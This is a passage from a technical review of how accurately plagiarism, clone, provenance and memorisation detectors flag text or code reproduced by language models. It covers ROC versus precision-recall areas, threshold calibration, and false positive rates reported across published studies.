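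Saito and Rehmsmeier's real example is software that searches genomes for the genes of microRNAs, which are short regulatory molecules. On one test set, with 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, RNAmicro had the highest ROC area of the five programs tested, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower ROC area, 0.772, and about twice the precision-recall area, 0.106. Neither program is good enough for a user to trust its flags, and the ROC areas don't show this. Saito and Rehmsmeier also reviewed 33 studies that used classifiers on uneven data, of which 22 reported ROC results and four reported precision-recall.

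McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the widespread belief that the precision-recall area is better than the ROC area for comparing models when true cases are rare. They prove that the two areas weight errors differently. The ROC area is based on the false positive rate at the score of each true case, averaged with equal weight. For the precision-recall area, each rate is first divided by the share of all outputs that score higher, which gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. The base rate also appears directly in the precision-recall formula, but only as a multiplier that is the same for every detector tested on the same data.

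A small example shows the effect. Rank 100 outputs by score, with the only two copies in 2nd and 11th place. The ROC area is 0.949. Average precision, a common approximation of the precision-recall area, is the mean of the precision at the two copies: (1/2 + 2/11)/2, or 0.34. Now improve the detector a little in one of two ways:

- Move the upper copy from 2nd to 1st. The ROC area becomes 0.954 and average precision becomes 0.59.
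- Move the lower copy from 11th to 10th. The ROC area again becomes 0.954, but average precision only reaches 0.35.

McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area when nobody knows yet how people will use the detector, or when missed cases are the more serious error. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

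The precision-recall area can unfairly favour groups where true cases are more common. In one simulation, two groups had base rates of 5% and 1%, and each step made the change that most improved the overall precision-recall area. The detector improved for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse for the 1% group. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar base rates and clearer where the rates differed more. An auditor who uses one detector for both song lyrics and legal documents could have the same problem if the model recites lyrics much more often.

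To trace how the belief spread, they also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. McDermott and colleagues object to treating the rarity of true cases as sufficient reason to rank models by the area under the precision-recall curve. They accept the curve itself as a way to tell users how a detector will perform. Saito and Rehmsmeier mostly defend the curve, though they cite the areas in support. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) takes a third position, arguing that people confuse rarity with the cost of errors and that neither plot adds much useful information to the summary measures.

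When reviewers must read every flag, the top of the ranking matters most, so McDermott and colleagues' own advice suggests using the area under the precision-recall curve. But precision depends on the base rate, so an area measured in a test does not carry over to an audit with a different base rate. Sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate carries over better, because the auditor can combine it with an estimate of the audit's base rate to estimate precision.

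### Calibrating on known innocents

An auditor can measure the false positive rate without finding any copies, by testing the detector on outputs that cannot be copies of the reference material. One way to ensure this is to use reference material published after the model's training ended. Unless the model can search the web, any resemblance to that material is a coincidence or comes from an older source that both share. Adham and colleagues gathered such code, posted between August 2023 and April 2024, after the training of 11 of their models, though they used it to study how familiar code affects the detection of AI writing.

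The auditor scores these innocent outputs and sets the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores. With 1,000 innocent outputs and a target false positive rate of 1%, the obvious choice is a threshold that flags the ten highest-scoring outputs.

A threshold set so that no more than 5% of the innocent scores in a sample are above it can still have a true false positive rate over 5%, because the sample may by chance contain too few high innocent scores. Tong and colleagues set thresholds this way on 1,000 data sets drawn from their two bell curves, with about 500 innocent scores in each set. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false positive rate under 5%. Cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, did no better.

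Their solution is to allow fewer flags in the sample. If the actual false positive rate were exactly 1%, the number of flags among 1,000 innocent outputs would follow a binomial distribution with an average of ten. The probability of four or fewer flags would be about 3%, and of five or fewer about 7%. So an auditor who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% should set the threshold just above the fifth-highest score, leaving four flags. The higher threshold reduces sensitivity, typically from about 37% to 28% in the bell-curve example.

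The sample must also include at least 299 innocent outputs to show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 1%, even if the threshold is above every score in the sample. The minimum is 2,995 for a rate below 0.1% and 29,956 for a rate below 0.01%.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration outputs are like the innocent outputs in the audit. An auditor who calibrates on essays and then audits code has no guarantee. The auditor should also compare the calibration outputs against the full index, since a larger index gives more chances of a false match. The calibration outputs must not be ones that the developers used to build the detector.

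Calibration can also fail outright. If 0.5% of innocent outputs get the maximum score, any threshold low enough to flag anything has a false positive rate of at least 0.5%. The WizardCoder experiment had this problem because some completions of functions the model had never seen got the maximum score of 1.

### LiCoEval's rule and its tests

Xu and colleagues gave WizardCoder everything in a file up to the body of a function, including the header, the imports, and the function's name, inputs and written description. The model filled in the body, always choosing the most probable next token. They scored the generated body's similarity to the original using shared sequences of up to four words, estimated Jaccard similarity and edit distance, and kept the highest of the three scores.

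The 10,000 unseen functions came from projects with restrictive licences, which the makers of the model's training set had tried to leave out. Any function with an estimated Jaccard similarity above 0.2 to something in the training set was discarded.

High similarity to a long or complex function was common only for the training functions, as were identical comments. The rule therefore adds conditions on length, complexity and comments to the similarity score. The reasoning is that each extra line or branch makes a coincidental match less likely, and that two people rarely word a comment the same way.

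Xu and colleagues chose these conditions after looking at the same 20,000 completions, so that first sample, with its 24 flags, was not an independent test. For an independent test, they drew another 10,000 functions of each kind and added a second model, Poro-34B, which was trained on the same code. WizardCoder produced 31 of the 33 matches in these new samples and Poro produced two. None came from the unseen functions.

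An error rate can be above zero even when a test finds no errors in 10,000 trials. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the *p* that makes this probability 0.05. For large *n*, this limit is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 10,000 unseen functions, the upper limit is 0.03%, or three in 10,000. The two models' completions do not count as 20,000 independent trials, because the models learned from the same code and completed the same functions.

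A false positive rate under 0.03% is very good, but three features of the test affect how far it applies:

- Discarding unseen functions that resembled the training set probably also discarded a lot of ordinary code, the kind that programmers write alike. Coincidental matches are most likely there, so the true rate may be higher.
- Xu and colleagues compared each completion only with the function it came from. An audit compares each output with everything in the index.
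- On the other hand, the model had the original function's name and description in front of it, which makes a coincidental match with that function more likely than in normal use.

The reported precision is 100%, since all 33 flags were training functions. By the rule of three, the true precision could be as low as about 91%. More importantly, half of the functions in the test came from the training set, and in practice recited code may be far rarer. If a company audits a million completions, 100 of them recited, and the rule catches half, it gets 50 correct flags. A false positive rate of 0.03%, which the test cannot rule out, would add 300 false ones, so six flags in seven would be wrong.

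The eight reviewers accepted nearly all of the pairs, for reasons that fit the rule well, such as matching variable names, comments and unusual coding patterns. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the rule had flagged every pair they saw. With no innocent pairs mixed in, a reviewer who accepted everything would have looked just as reliable. Their agreement is evidence that the flagged pairs look copied to experts, but we can learn little from it about how well experts tell copies from coincidences.

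The rule's sensitivity is unknown because nobody counted how many of the training functions the model had recited. If 1% of the 9,976 unflagged completions in the first sample were recited, the rule would have caught 24 of about 124 recitations, a sensitivity of 19%. The rule can't flag a function of ten lines or fewer, or one without comments, even if the model reproduces it perfectly. Xu and colleagues accept that the rule may miss many cases and describe it as a minimum standard that favours precision.

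LiCoEval then used the rule to compare 14 models, all now old. The test contains 4,187 Python functions that meet minimum length and complexity requirements, taken from widely reused files with a licence in the header.

| Model | Functions meeting the rule | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 | 2.17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 2.01% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 1.12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 | 0.98% |
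| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 | 0.88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | 0.69% |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | 27 | 0.64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25 | 0.60% |
| Qwen2-7B | 20 | 0.48% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 17 | 0.41% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 13 | 0.31% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 3 | 0.07% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 0.02% |
| GLM-4-9B | 0 | 0% |

For GLM-4, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.07%, so its score is not clearly different from CodeGemma's. When Xu and colleagues asked the models for the licences of the matching code, GPT-4o named the right one in 74% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 in none.

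These rates probably underestimate recitation on this test, because the rule misses an unknown number of cases. They probably overestimate everyday copying, because half of the functions came from files that appeared in 54 or more projects, and models are more likely to memorise code they have seen many times.

### Reporting every threshold

In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code Generated by ChatGPT*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo to write Java methods (functions) that already existed in popular projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how people may distribute modified versions. They requested five versions of each method and scored them with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that measures the share of matching tokens. They did not settle on a single threshold.

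They considered an exact threshold hard to justify, so they reported results in steps of 0.05 from 0.7 upwards. To check their choice of 0.7, they inspected a selection of responses with scores from 0.45 to 0.95. The vast majority of those above 0.7 looked suspicious, and only a few below it did. They relied on their own judgement and had no responses known to be copied or not copied to check it against.

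In the first experiment, the model saw only the method's signature (its name, inputs and output type) and its description. In the second, it also saw the rest of the class, meaning the surrounding code in the original file. Adding up the published bands gives the share of 6,917 methods for which the closest of the five versions reached each threshold:

| Threshold | Signature and description | With the rest of the class |
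|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.88% | 8.85% |
| 0.95 | 1.06% | 10.21% |
| 0.90 | 1.39% | 11.42% |
| 0.85 | 1.81% | 13.18% |
| 0.80 | 2.33% | 15.48% |
| 0.75 | 2.82% | 17.46% |
| 0.70 | 3.35% | 19.50% |

The surrounding code raises the rate at every threshold, by about sixfold at 0.7 and tenfold at 1. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. In the first experiment, taking the average of the five versions instead of the closest lowers the rate at 0.7 from 3.35% to 1.48%.

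The table gives flag rates, not error rates, and the study had no methods known to be uncopied for comparison. This gap matters most for the second column, because a programmer who can see the rest of a class may find only one natural way to write the missing method, and so may a model that has never seen the original. Some of the increase that Colombo and colleagues interpret as a greater risk of reproducing copyleft code may therefore be coincidence.

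One of their examples has the same ambiguity even without the surrounding code. The model wrote a method that matched the original with a score of 1 and printed the same message, "Too chaotic", which was not in the description. The message must have been in the model's training data. But the method solves a well-known programming puzzle, so the model could have learned the solution from any of the many copies online.

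Repeating the experiment on methods written in 2024 would help to separate the two explanations. OpenAI trained GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, so the test would show how often each threshold flags code that the model could not have memorised from the original.

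## Published accuracy of code detectors

Researchers have published accuracy figures for many code detectors, but the detectors do different jobs. Clone and plagiarism detectors check whether two programs are suspiciously alike. Provenance tools search a large collection for the likely source of a piece of code. Authorship classifiers estimate whether a machine wrote a piece of code.

Most studies publish sensitivity and precision, which depends on the mix of cases in the test set, but no false positive rate. If a study also gives the number of true cases, *P*, and of innocent ones, *N*, the false positive rate follows from them:

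false positive rate = sensitivity × (*P* / *N*) × (1 − precision) / precision.

Sensitivity times *P* is the number of correct flags. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) / precision gives the number of false flags, and dividing the result by *N* gives the rate of false flags.

### Plagiarism in contests and homework

JPlag, MOSS and Dolos all compare programs as sequences of tokens, and MOSS and Dolos both use winnowing. Slobodkin and Sadovnikov (2023), in *Towards a Dataset of Programming Contest Plagiarism in Java*, tested all three on solutions to contest problems. The solutions formed 125,481 pairs, nearly all innocent, so the researchers used another detector, BPlag, to discard the least similar 57%. One researcher then labelled 1,700 of the remaining pairs by hand and found 251 plagiarised and 660 innocent. They dropped the other 789 as too ambiguous to label.

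Each tool's settings and threshold were tuned on 230 pairs, with sensitivity weighted more heavily than precision, and tested on the other 681. JPlag found 83% of the plagiarised pairs with 66% precision, MOSS found 71% with 77% precision, and Dolos found 65% with 68% precision. Assuming the test pairs included the same proportion of plagiarised pairs as the whole set, the false positive rates were about 16% for JPlag, 8% for MOSS and 12% for Dolos.

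These rates are high partly because BPlag had already removed the easy innocent pairs. Assuming JPlag would have flagged none of the discarded pairs, its rate over all pairs would be nearer 7%. Dropping the ambiguous pairs probably lowered the rates by making the test easier than real use. Contestants also paste their own template code into every solution. When the researchers removed it by hand and retuned the tools, JPlag's precision rose to 75% with no loss of sensitivity.

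Similarity detectors are less reliable on short programs. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) cites a set of exercises in which MOSS flagged 93% of the submissions to some ten-line problems, although there was no evidence of cheating. The best solutions had the same structure. An audit of short functions from a coding assistant could have the same problem.

Sensitivity depends on how much the copier changed. In *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, Ebrahim and Joy (2026) combined the contest pairs with IRPlag, a collection of introductory programming tasks, and sorted the copies into six levels of disguise. At level 1 the copier changed only the comments and layout. At level 4 the copier reorganised functions, for example by splitting one into several, and at level 6 the copier rewrote the program's conditions. The area under JPlag's ROC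 curve fell from 0.993 at level 1 to 0.739 at level 4 and 0.514 at level 6, which is barely better than guessing. For Dolos it fell from 0.998 to 0.842 and then 0.690.

Ebrahim and Joy report areas under curves because small changes in the threshold can shift the results a lot, so they give no sensitivity at any particular threshold. Their IRPlag results also show that a high share of plagiarised pairs can make a detector look better than it is. JPlag's average precision was 0.836, but random ranking would have scored about 0.79 because 365 of the 460 pairs were plagiarised. JPlag's ROC area on the same pairs was only 0.557.

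*MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on machine-learning competitions, used Dolos to check whether the agents had copied code published for the same competitions. Human reviewers were to examine any file scoring above 60%, and they found no plagiarism. This is good evidence against near-verbatim copying but weak evidence against disguised copying. In the first 1,000 pairs that Slobodkin and Sadovnikov labelled, plagiarised pairs scored as low as 17% with Dolos and 0 with JPlag and MOSS.

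### Clones that share a task

Clone detectors look for similar code whether or not anyone copied it, often because duplicated code is harder to maintain. Their standard test is BigCloneBench. Its makers searched 25,000 open-source Java projects for methods that perform one of 43 tasks, such as copying a file, and classified the candidates by hand. Any two methods that perform the same task count as a clone pair, which gives more than 8 million pairs.

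Heinze (2026), in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, tested eight detectors on a widely used part of BigCloneBench, with 56,820 clone pairs and 358,596 non-clone pairs. Five were neural networks trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. One of these, CodeBERT, found 96% of the clones with a precision of 92%, which works out to a false positive rate of about 1.3%. The three conventional tools each found about 1% of the clones. One of them, NiCad, tidies up the code and then measures the longest common subsequence, here with a similarity threshold of 70%.

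Heinze then ran the same trained networks on four other collections. Their F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) fell by about 41% on average. On SeSaMe, which has 66 similar and 546 dissimilar pairs of methods from large Java projects, CodeBERT flagged 94% of the similar pairs but also about 64% of the dissimilar ones. NiCad flagged 45% of the similar pairs and none of the dissimilar ones, though by the rule of three its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. On a collection of answers to programming questions, NiCad found only 2% of the clones.

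CodeBERT did even worse on FEMPD, a collection of methods that people and automated tests had checked for identical behaviour. It flagged about 94% of the pairs that were not clones, yet its precision was still 62%, the same as NiCad's. Flagging pairs at random would achieve about the same precision, because 61% of the pairs in FEMPD are clones. Heinze's comparison of 50% precision to a coin flip holds only when half of the pairs are clones.

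### Wrong labels

Part of the networks' success on BigCloneBench comes from errors in the benchmark's own labels (label noise). For instance, two methods may be labelled clones because both copy a file, even though one of them mainly does something else. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) re-checked 406 of the clone pairs with the least text in common. They estimate that 93.9% of such pairs are mislabelled, or 84.4% on a more lenient count. For *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful* (2022), they had found 86% in a sample. They also reviewed 179 papers that use BigCloneBench and concluded that the wrong labels threaten the results of most of them.

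The effect on measured accuracy is easy to calculate if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to whatever the detector responds to. Let *s* be the detector's true sensitivity, *f* its true false positive rate, and *a* the share of labelled clones that are not clones. The real clones get flagged at rate *s* and the mislabelled pairs at rate *f*, so

measured sensitivity = (1 − *a*) × *s* + *a* × *f*.

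If 93.9% of the pairs labelled as clones are mislabelled, a detector with a true sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% will have a measured sensitivity of only 6.4%. The conventional tools' measured sensitivity of 1% on BigCloneBench, where most of the labelled clones evidently have little text in common, is therefore weaker evidence against the tools than it seems.

Neural networks, by contrast, benefit from the wrong labels because they are trained on them. Suppose a network scores 95% sensitivity on a set of pairs labelled as clones, of which only 6.1% are real clones. Even if it flags every real clone, it must also flag about 95% of the mislabelled pairs, and the benchmark counts each of these as a success. A network can reach such a score partly by using shared variable and method names, which are common in the benchmark's loosest clone pairs and rare in its other pairs.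 A simple model given only the names that occur can therefore do about as well as a deep network.

Errors among the supposedly innocent items distort the false positive rate. If a share *b* of them are really true cases, then

measured false positive rate = (1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *s*.

If a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a true false positive rate of 0.01%, mislabeling one copied item as innocent in every hundred items labeled innocent raises the measured false positive rate to about 0.9%, or 90 times the true rate. Measuring a rate of 0.01% therefore requires a set of innocent items with far fewer than one wrong label in 10,000. Code published after a model's training can fail to meet this requirement, because some of it will be copied from older projects that the model saw.

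BigCloneBench cannot be used to measure the precision of a tool run over the full 25,000 projects, because the tool will flag many pairs that nobody labelled. *Oreo* (2018), which introduced a clone detector of that name, used human judges instead. They checked 400 flagged pairs from each tool without knowing which tool had flagged them. Precision was 99% for NiCad, 89.5% for Oreo and 34.8% for an older tool, Deckard. These figures do not depend on the benchmark's labels, but they apply only to that collection of projects and do not provide a false positive rate.

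### Finding the source of generated code

A provenance tool has to compare a piece of code with an enormous index. In HybridSourceTracker, built by Gurioli and colleagues, an embedding search picks 100 candidates and winnowing ranks them. Winnowing alone took about 11 times as long per query for every tenfold increase in the index. The embedding search follows links between similar items in a layered graph, so its time grows only with the logarithm of the index size. Ranking the 100 candidates takes about 0.3 milliseconds however large the index is. The researchers project response times under a second for billions of items, but they tested accuracy on indexes of at most 100,000 items.

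The speed costs accuracy on short fragments. The researchers measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a search 1 if the true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and averages over the searches. They altered some names in about half of the test fragments:

| Fragment length in tokens | 7 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winnowing alone | 20.4% | 46.0% | 68.3% | 84.2% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
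| HybridSourceTracker | 10.5% | 35.0% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 95.4% | 99.3% |

Thirty tokens is about four lines of code. If the embedding search leaves the true source out of its 100 candidates, winnowing cannot find it, and this happened in about a fifth of the searches across all lengths. Doubling the number of candidates barely helped. The comparison may also put winnowing at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers kept only 16 bits of each hash. That allows 65,536 different values, so unrelated code will often collide.

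Every test fragment came from a file in the index, and the system always returns its closest matches. The figures therefore measure how well it finds an existing source, not how often it suggests a source for code that has none.

*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) presents a Copilot extension for models whose training data is secret. The extension asks a language model to search the web for code like the generated code, keeps only the links whose code passes a similarity threshold, then looks for a licence. For 100 programming tasks, the searches returned 263 links, and two of the researchers rated only 14 of them highly relevant. With filtering, precision on these tasks was 90% at a minimum cloning ratio (a score from a clone detector) of 0.5 and 100% at 0.8. But if only the 14 highly relevant links count as correct, the 100% is based on at most 14 links, and the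 true precision could be as low as about 81%.

Bifolco and colleagues did not measure sensitivity, because nobody knows the true sources of the generated code. They present a match as evidence of similarity, not origin, since the code on the web may itself have come from an AI. Licence detection found 131 licences for these tasks, of which 120 were correct. Most of the errors came from confusing a web page's licence with the code's.

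AboutCode, an open-source project that builds tools to identify where code came from, had to choose between missed copies and false flags. In AboutCode's *Testing for approximate search* (2024), matching failed on generated clones with different variable names and comments, and sequence length affected both kinds of error. The developers decided to replace names and keywords with abstract symbols before matching, as the structural detectors do.

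AboutCode's *Testing for live approximate search of GenAI code* reports a test of its matching on 100 JavaScript programs from GPT-4.1. The index held the 50,000 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, that other packages most depend on. Thirty of the programs matched fragments of existing code. Some matches were real finds, including code copied from a package related to the one in the prompt. Others involved fragments found in many packages, such as the standard list of codes for coloured text in a terminal, and AboutCode calls these "essentially false positives". It does not say how many of the 30 were of this kind, so precision cannot be calculated from the test.

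The 30% is also no estimate of ordinary copying. Each prompt named a popular package and asked for code similar to it.

### Whether a machine wrote the code

Authorship classifiers look for a machine's style and need no reference index. In *Is This You, LLM?*, Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli trained one classifier for ten programming languages. The human code came from Rosetta Code, a website where people post solutions to the same tasks in many languages. The machine-written code came from StarCoder2, an open code model, which translated human solutions from one language into another. Average accuracy across the languages was 84.1%, plus or minus 3.8 points.

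The two classes were the same size, so accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The false positive and false negative rates must therefore add up to about 32%, or 16% each if they are equal. Every machine-written program in this set is a translation of a specific human-written program. The classifier had to tell the two apart by style, whereas a provenance tool would have to match each translation to its source.

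*CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, built from 10,000 human-written files in ten languages and about 200,000 AI versions of them. Ten commercial-grade models wrote the AI versions from summaries of the human files, and the set also includes paraphrased copies of the AI code. The human files date from May 2022 or earlier, when few people used code models. The study tested ten detectors and reported their sensitivity at false positive rates of 10% and 1%, and their F1 at each detector's best threshold. Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate is more useful than F1 here, because flagging every file in the full collection would produce an F1 of about 0.98. But each language has only 300 human test files, so a 1% false positive rate for one language means three false flags.

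Guo and colleagues also deliberately kept regurgitated code out of CodeMirage by rejecting any AI version whose BLEU score (a measure of shared token sequences) against the human original reached 0.5. A detector could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark and still be useless for finding copied code.

### Figures an auditor of copying can use

The sign ≈ marks a figure calculated from other published numbers.

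| Study | Detector | Test set | Share of true cases | Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and Sadovnikov | JPlag | 681 pairs of contest programs | ≈28% | Tuned on 230 other pairs | 83% | ≈16% |
| Same | MOSS | Same | ≈28% | Tuned the same way | 71% | ≈8% |
| Same | Dolos | Same | ≈28% | Tuned the same way | 65% | ≈12% |
| Ebrahim and Joy | JPlag | IRPlag, 460 pairs | 79% | None (ROC area 0.557) | Not reported | Not reported |
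| Same | Dolos | Same | 79% | None (ROC area 0.717) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Heinze | CodeBERT | BigCloneBench, 415,416 pairs | 14% | The model's own | 96% | ≈1.3% |
| Same | NiCad | Same | 14% | 70% similarity | 1% | ≈0.01% |
| Same | CodeBERT | SeSaMe, 612 pairs | 11% | The model's own | 94% | ≈64% |
| Same | NiCad | Same | 11% | 70% similarity | 45% | 0% |
| Gurioli and colleagues | HybridSourceTracker | Index of 100,000 code snippets | 100% | None (ranks sources) | Mean reciprocal rank 89.6% at 60 tokens | None, as there were no innocent cases |
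| Bifolco and colleagues | CodeGenLink | 263 links for 100 tasks | 5% | Cloning ratio 0.8 | Not reported | Not reported (precision 100%) |
| AboutCode | Approximate matching | 100 GPT-4.1 programs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported (30 flags) |
| Gurioli and colleagues | Ten-language authorship classifier | Human and StarCoder2 programs | 50% | The model's own | ≈84% if both errors are equal | ≈16% if both errors are equal |
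| Guo and colleagues | Ten authorship detectors | CodeMirage, about 210,000 files | ≈95% | Set for each false positive rate | One figure per detector | Fixed at 1% and 10% |

The contest results are the closest to what an auditor of copied code needs, because the labeller was looking for copying and the innocent pairs were honest solutions to the same problem. But these rates are for a single pair. At a false positive rate of 8% per comparison, a hundred independent comparisons would flag almost every innocent output. Most of a large index is unrelated to any given output and would rarely match it, but the index may contain hundreds of solutions to a common programming task. The auditor would need a much stricter threshold, and 660 innocent pairs are too few to test one.

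HybridSourceTracker's figures can be used to estimate how often a search will find the right source, if that source is in the index and the copy has at most a few changed names. The BigCloneBench scores mostly measure agreement with unreliable labels of whether two pieces of code perform the same task, and the authorship scores measure style.

The LiCoEval rule has the best evidence for a low false positive rate when detecting copied code, but its sensitivity is unknown. An auditor could measure both rates by adding known copies to the uncopied outputs used for calibration. The auditor could make these copies by cutting fragments from indexed files and changing the names and some statements.

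## Published accuracy of text detectors

A plagiarism checker's similarity percentage has a false positive rate only once someone sets a threshold for acting on it, and that rate depends on how much innocent writing overlaps with existing text. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap for both people and chatbots in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*.

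### How much innocent writing overlaps

The researchers searched ten terabytes of web text, collected up to March 2022, for every stretch of 50 or more characters that also appeared in the text under test. A text's overlap rate is the share of its characters inside such stretches. They tested answers from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, along with human writing consisting of stories and explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb. All the human writing was posted in May 2024 or later, so none of it could match its own copy in the web text.

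The models' average overlap rates ranged from 7% to 15%. The median for human writers was zero in all three kinds of writing, but the average for human film reviews was over 7%, because some reviewers had copied. The researchers traced the sources of all 135 reviews with an overlap rate of at least 80%. They found 101 copies of older IMDb reviews and 21 copies from other websites.

At an 80% threshold, precision is at least 90%, and the other 13 flags give a false positive rate of about 0.3% at most. That is a good result for finding reviews copied nearly whole. The sensitivity is unknown because nobody looked for copying in the reviews below 80%, where a longer review with one copied paragraph would probably score.

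A single 50-character match is much weaker evidence because it is only eight or nine words long. One of Llama 3.1's matches was "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Nearly all of the models' answers contained a match of 30 characters, about 2.5% contained one of 100, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

Aerni and colleagues also asked the models for news articles about events from before and after their training data ended. The overlap rate was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The overlap in articles about later events must come from stock phrasing or older articles, because the models could not have read about those events.

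### From a skewed score to a share

In COPYBENCH, the 2024 test of copying from novels, Chen and colleagues reported the share of model continuations with a ROUGE-L score above 0.8. They chose this measure because most continuations had little in common with the book and a few were nearly identical to it, which an average would hide. If one continuation in ten scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.2, the average is 0.275, the same as for a model that always scores 0.275 and never copies anything.

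The share depends on the prompts and the version of the model. It fell from 10.5% for the large Llama 3 model to 0.2% for the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The tuned model recited less in response to these prompts, but it may still have retained text from the books. Chen and colleagues didn't test novels that the models had never seen, so they didn't measure a false positive rate, although a chance match of 40 out of 50 words in the right order is very unlikely.

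One benchmark measures copied plots by having a small language model read each generated story and decide which events from a novel's summary appear in it. Compared with human annotations of a sample, this method had a sensitivity of 87%, a precision of 68% and an accuracy of 89%, which together imply a false positive rate of about 10% per event. With an average of 19 events listed per novel, a story that borrowed nothing would be credited with about two of them. The benchmark counts a story as copying only if it passes a threshold of five events, so most of these errors don't change the result.

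### How long a match has to be

Researchers who study memorisation usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, to say that a model has reproduced its training data. According to OpenAI, the longest passage that experts found in the New York Times case was 43 words, which would meet this threshold, but the second longest would not.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used a much lower minimum of five matching words in a row. Its researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 extra training on some authors' books, then prompted them with detailed plot summaries of passages from other books, 100 times per passage. A word of a book counted as reproduced if any output contained it in a matching run of at least that length. On this measure, the models reproduced as much as 85–90% of a book.

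Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that these coverage figures are invalid. Anyone could write a phrase such as "two cups on the table", and pooling outputs makes coincidental matches more likely. If each output had a 1% chance of covering a given word by coincidence, 100 independent outputs would have a 63% chance of covering it. The plot summaries also supplied names, events and their order, so a capable model could rebuild a short phrase from the prompt. The researchers removed any five-word sequence that also occurred in the prompt, but this does not catch a phrase assembled from scattered words. In 24 of the 243 book-model pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no output shared a run of more than 20 words with its passage.

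The study lacks a negative control that repeats the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained. The researchers ran a different control, giving the models extra training on synthetic stories instead of real books. GPT-4o then covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% without any extra training. Cooper objects that the researchers cannot treat 19.4% as almost nothing in a control and as a fifth of a book in the main results. The 19.4% isn't a false positive rate either, because GPT-4o's original training probably included the novel and the model may have remembered some of it.

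Cooper co-authored rival measurements and so has a stake in the dispute, but the argument about the missing control holds regardless. Cooper also accepts that the longest runs in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, up to about 460 words, are real reproduction.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measures copying by counting only long, nearly verbatim passages and dividing their total length by the length of the book. On four commercial models, the results ranged from almost an entire book to very little, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. The researchers first used a looser match to decide whether a book was worth pursuing, but made no claims based on it. An auditor could likewise use a loose threshold to choose what to examine and a strict one to report copying.

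### Detectors of machine-written text

Tools such as GPTZero and Pangram are designed to detect machine-written text, not copying. Researchers have tested their false positive rates far more thoroughly than those of similarity detectors, because almost anything written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can serve as a human-written sample. The results are useful to an auditor of copying because they show how false positive rates change with the type of text.

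Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant wrote at least five essays of 250 to 500 words. The false positive rates come from the 2020 to 2022 applications and assume that nobody used AI in them. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT came out. GPTZero labels a document as AI-written, human or mixed, with a confidence level. Pangram uses similar labels without one. The ranges below cover those three years.

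| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

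These rates are low, at least for the strictest labels. But counting "mixed" as a flag makes Pangram's rate more than ten times higher. Measuring the share of applicants wrongly flagged, instead of the share of essays, makes every rate about four or five times higher, because each applicant has at least five chances to be wrongly flagged. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 2.8% of essays would wrongly flag 13% of applicants with five essays, close to the 11.9% observed.

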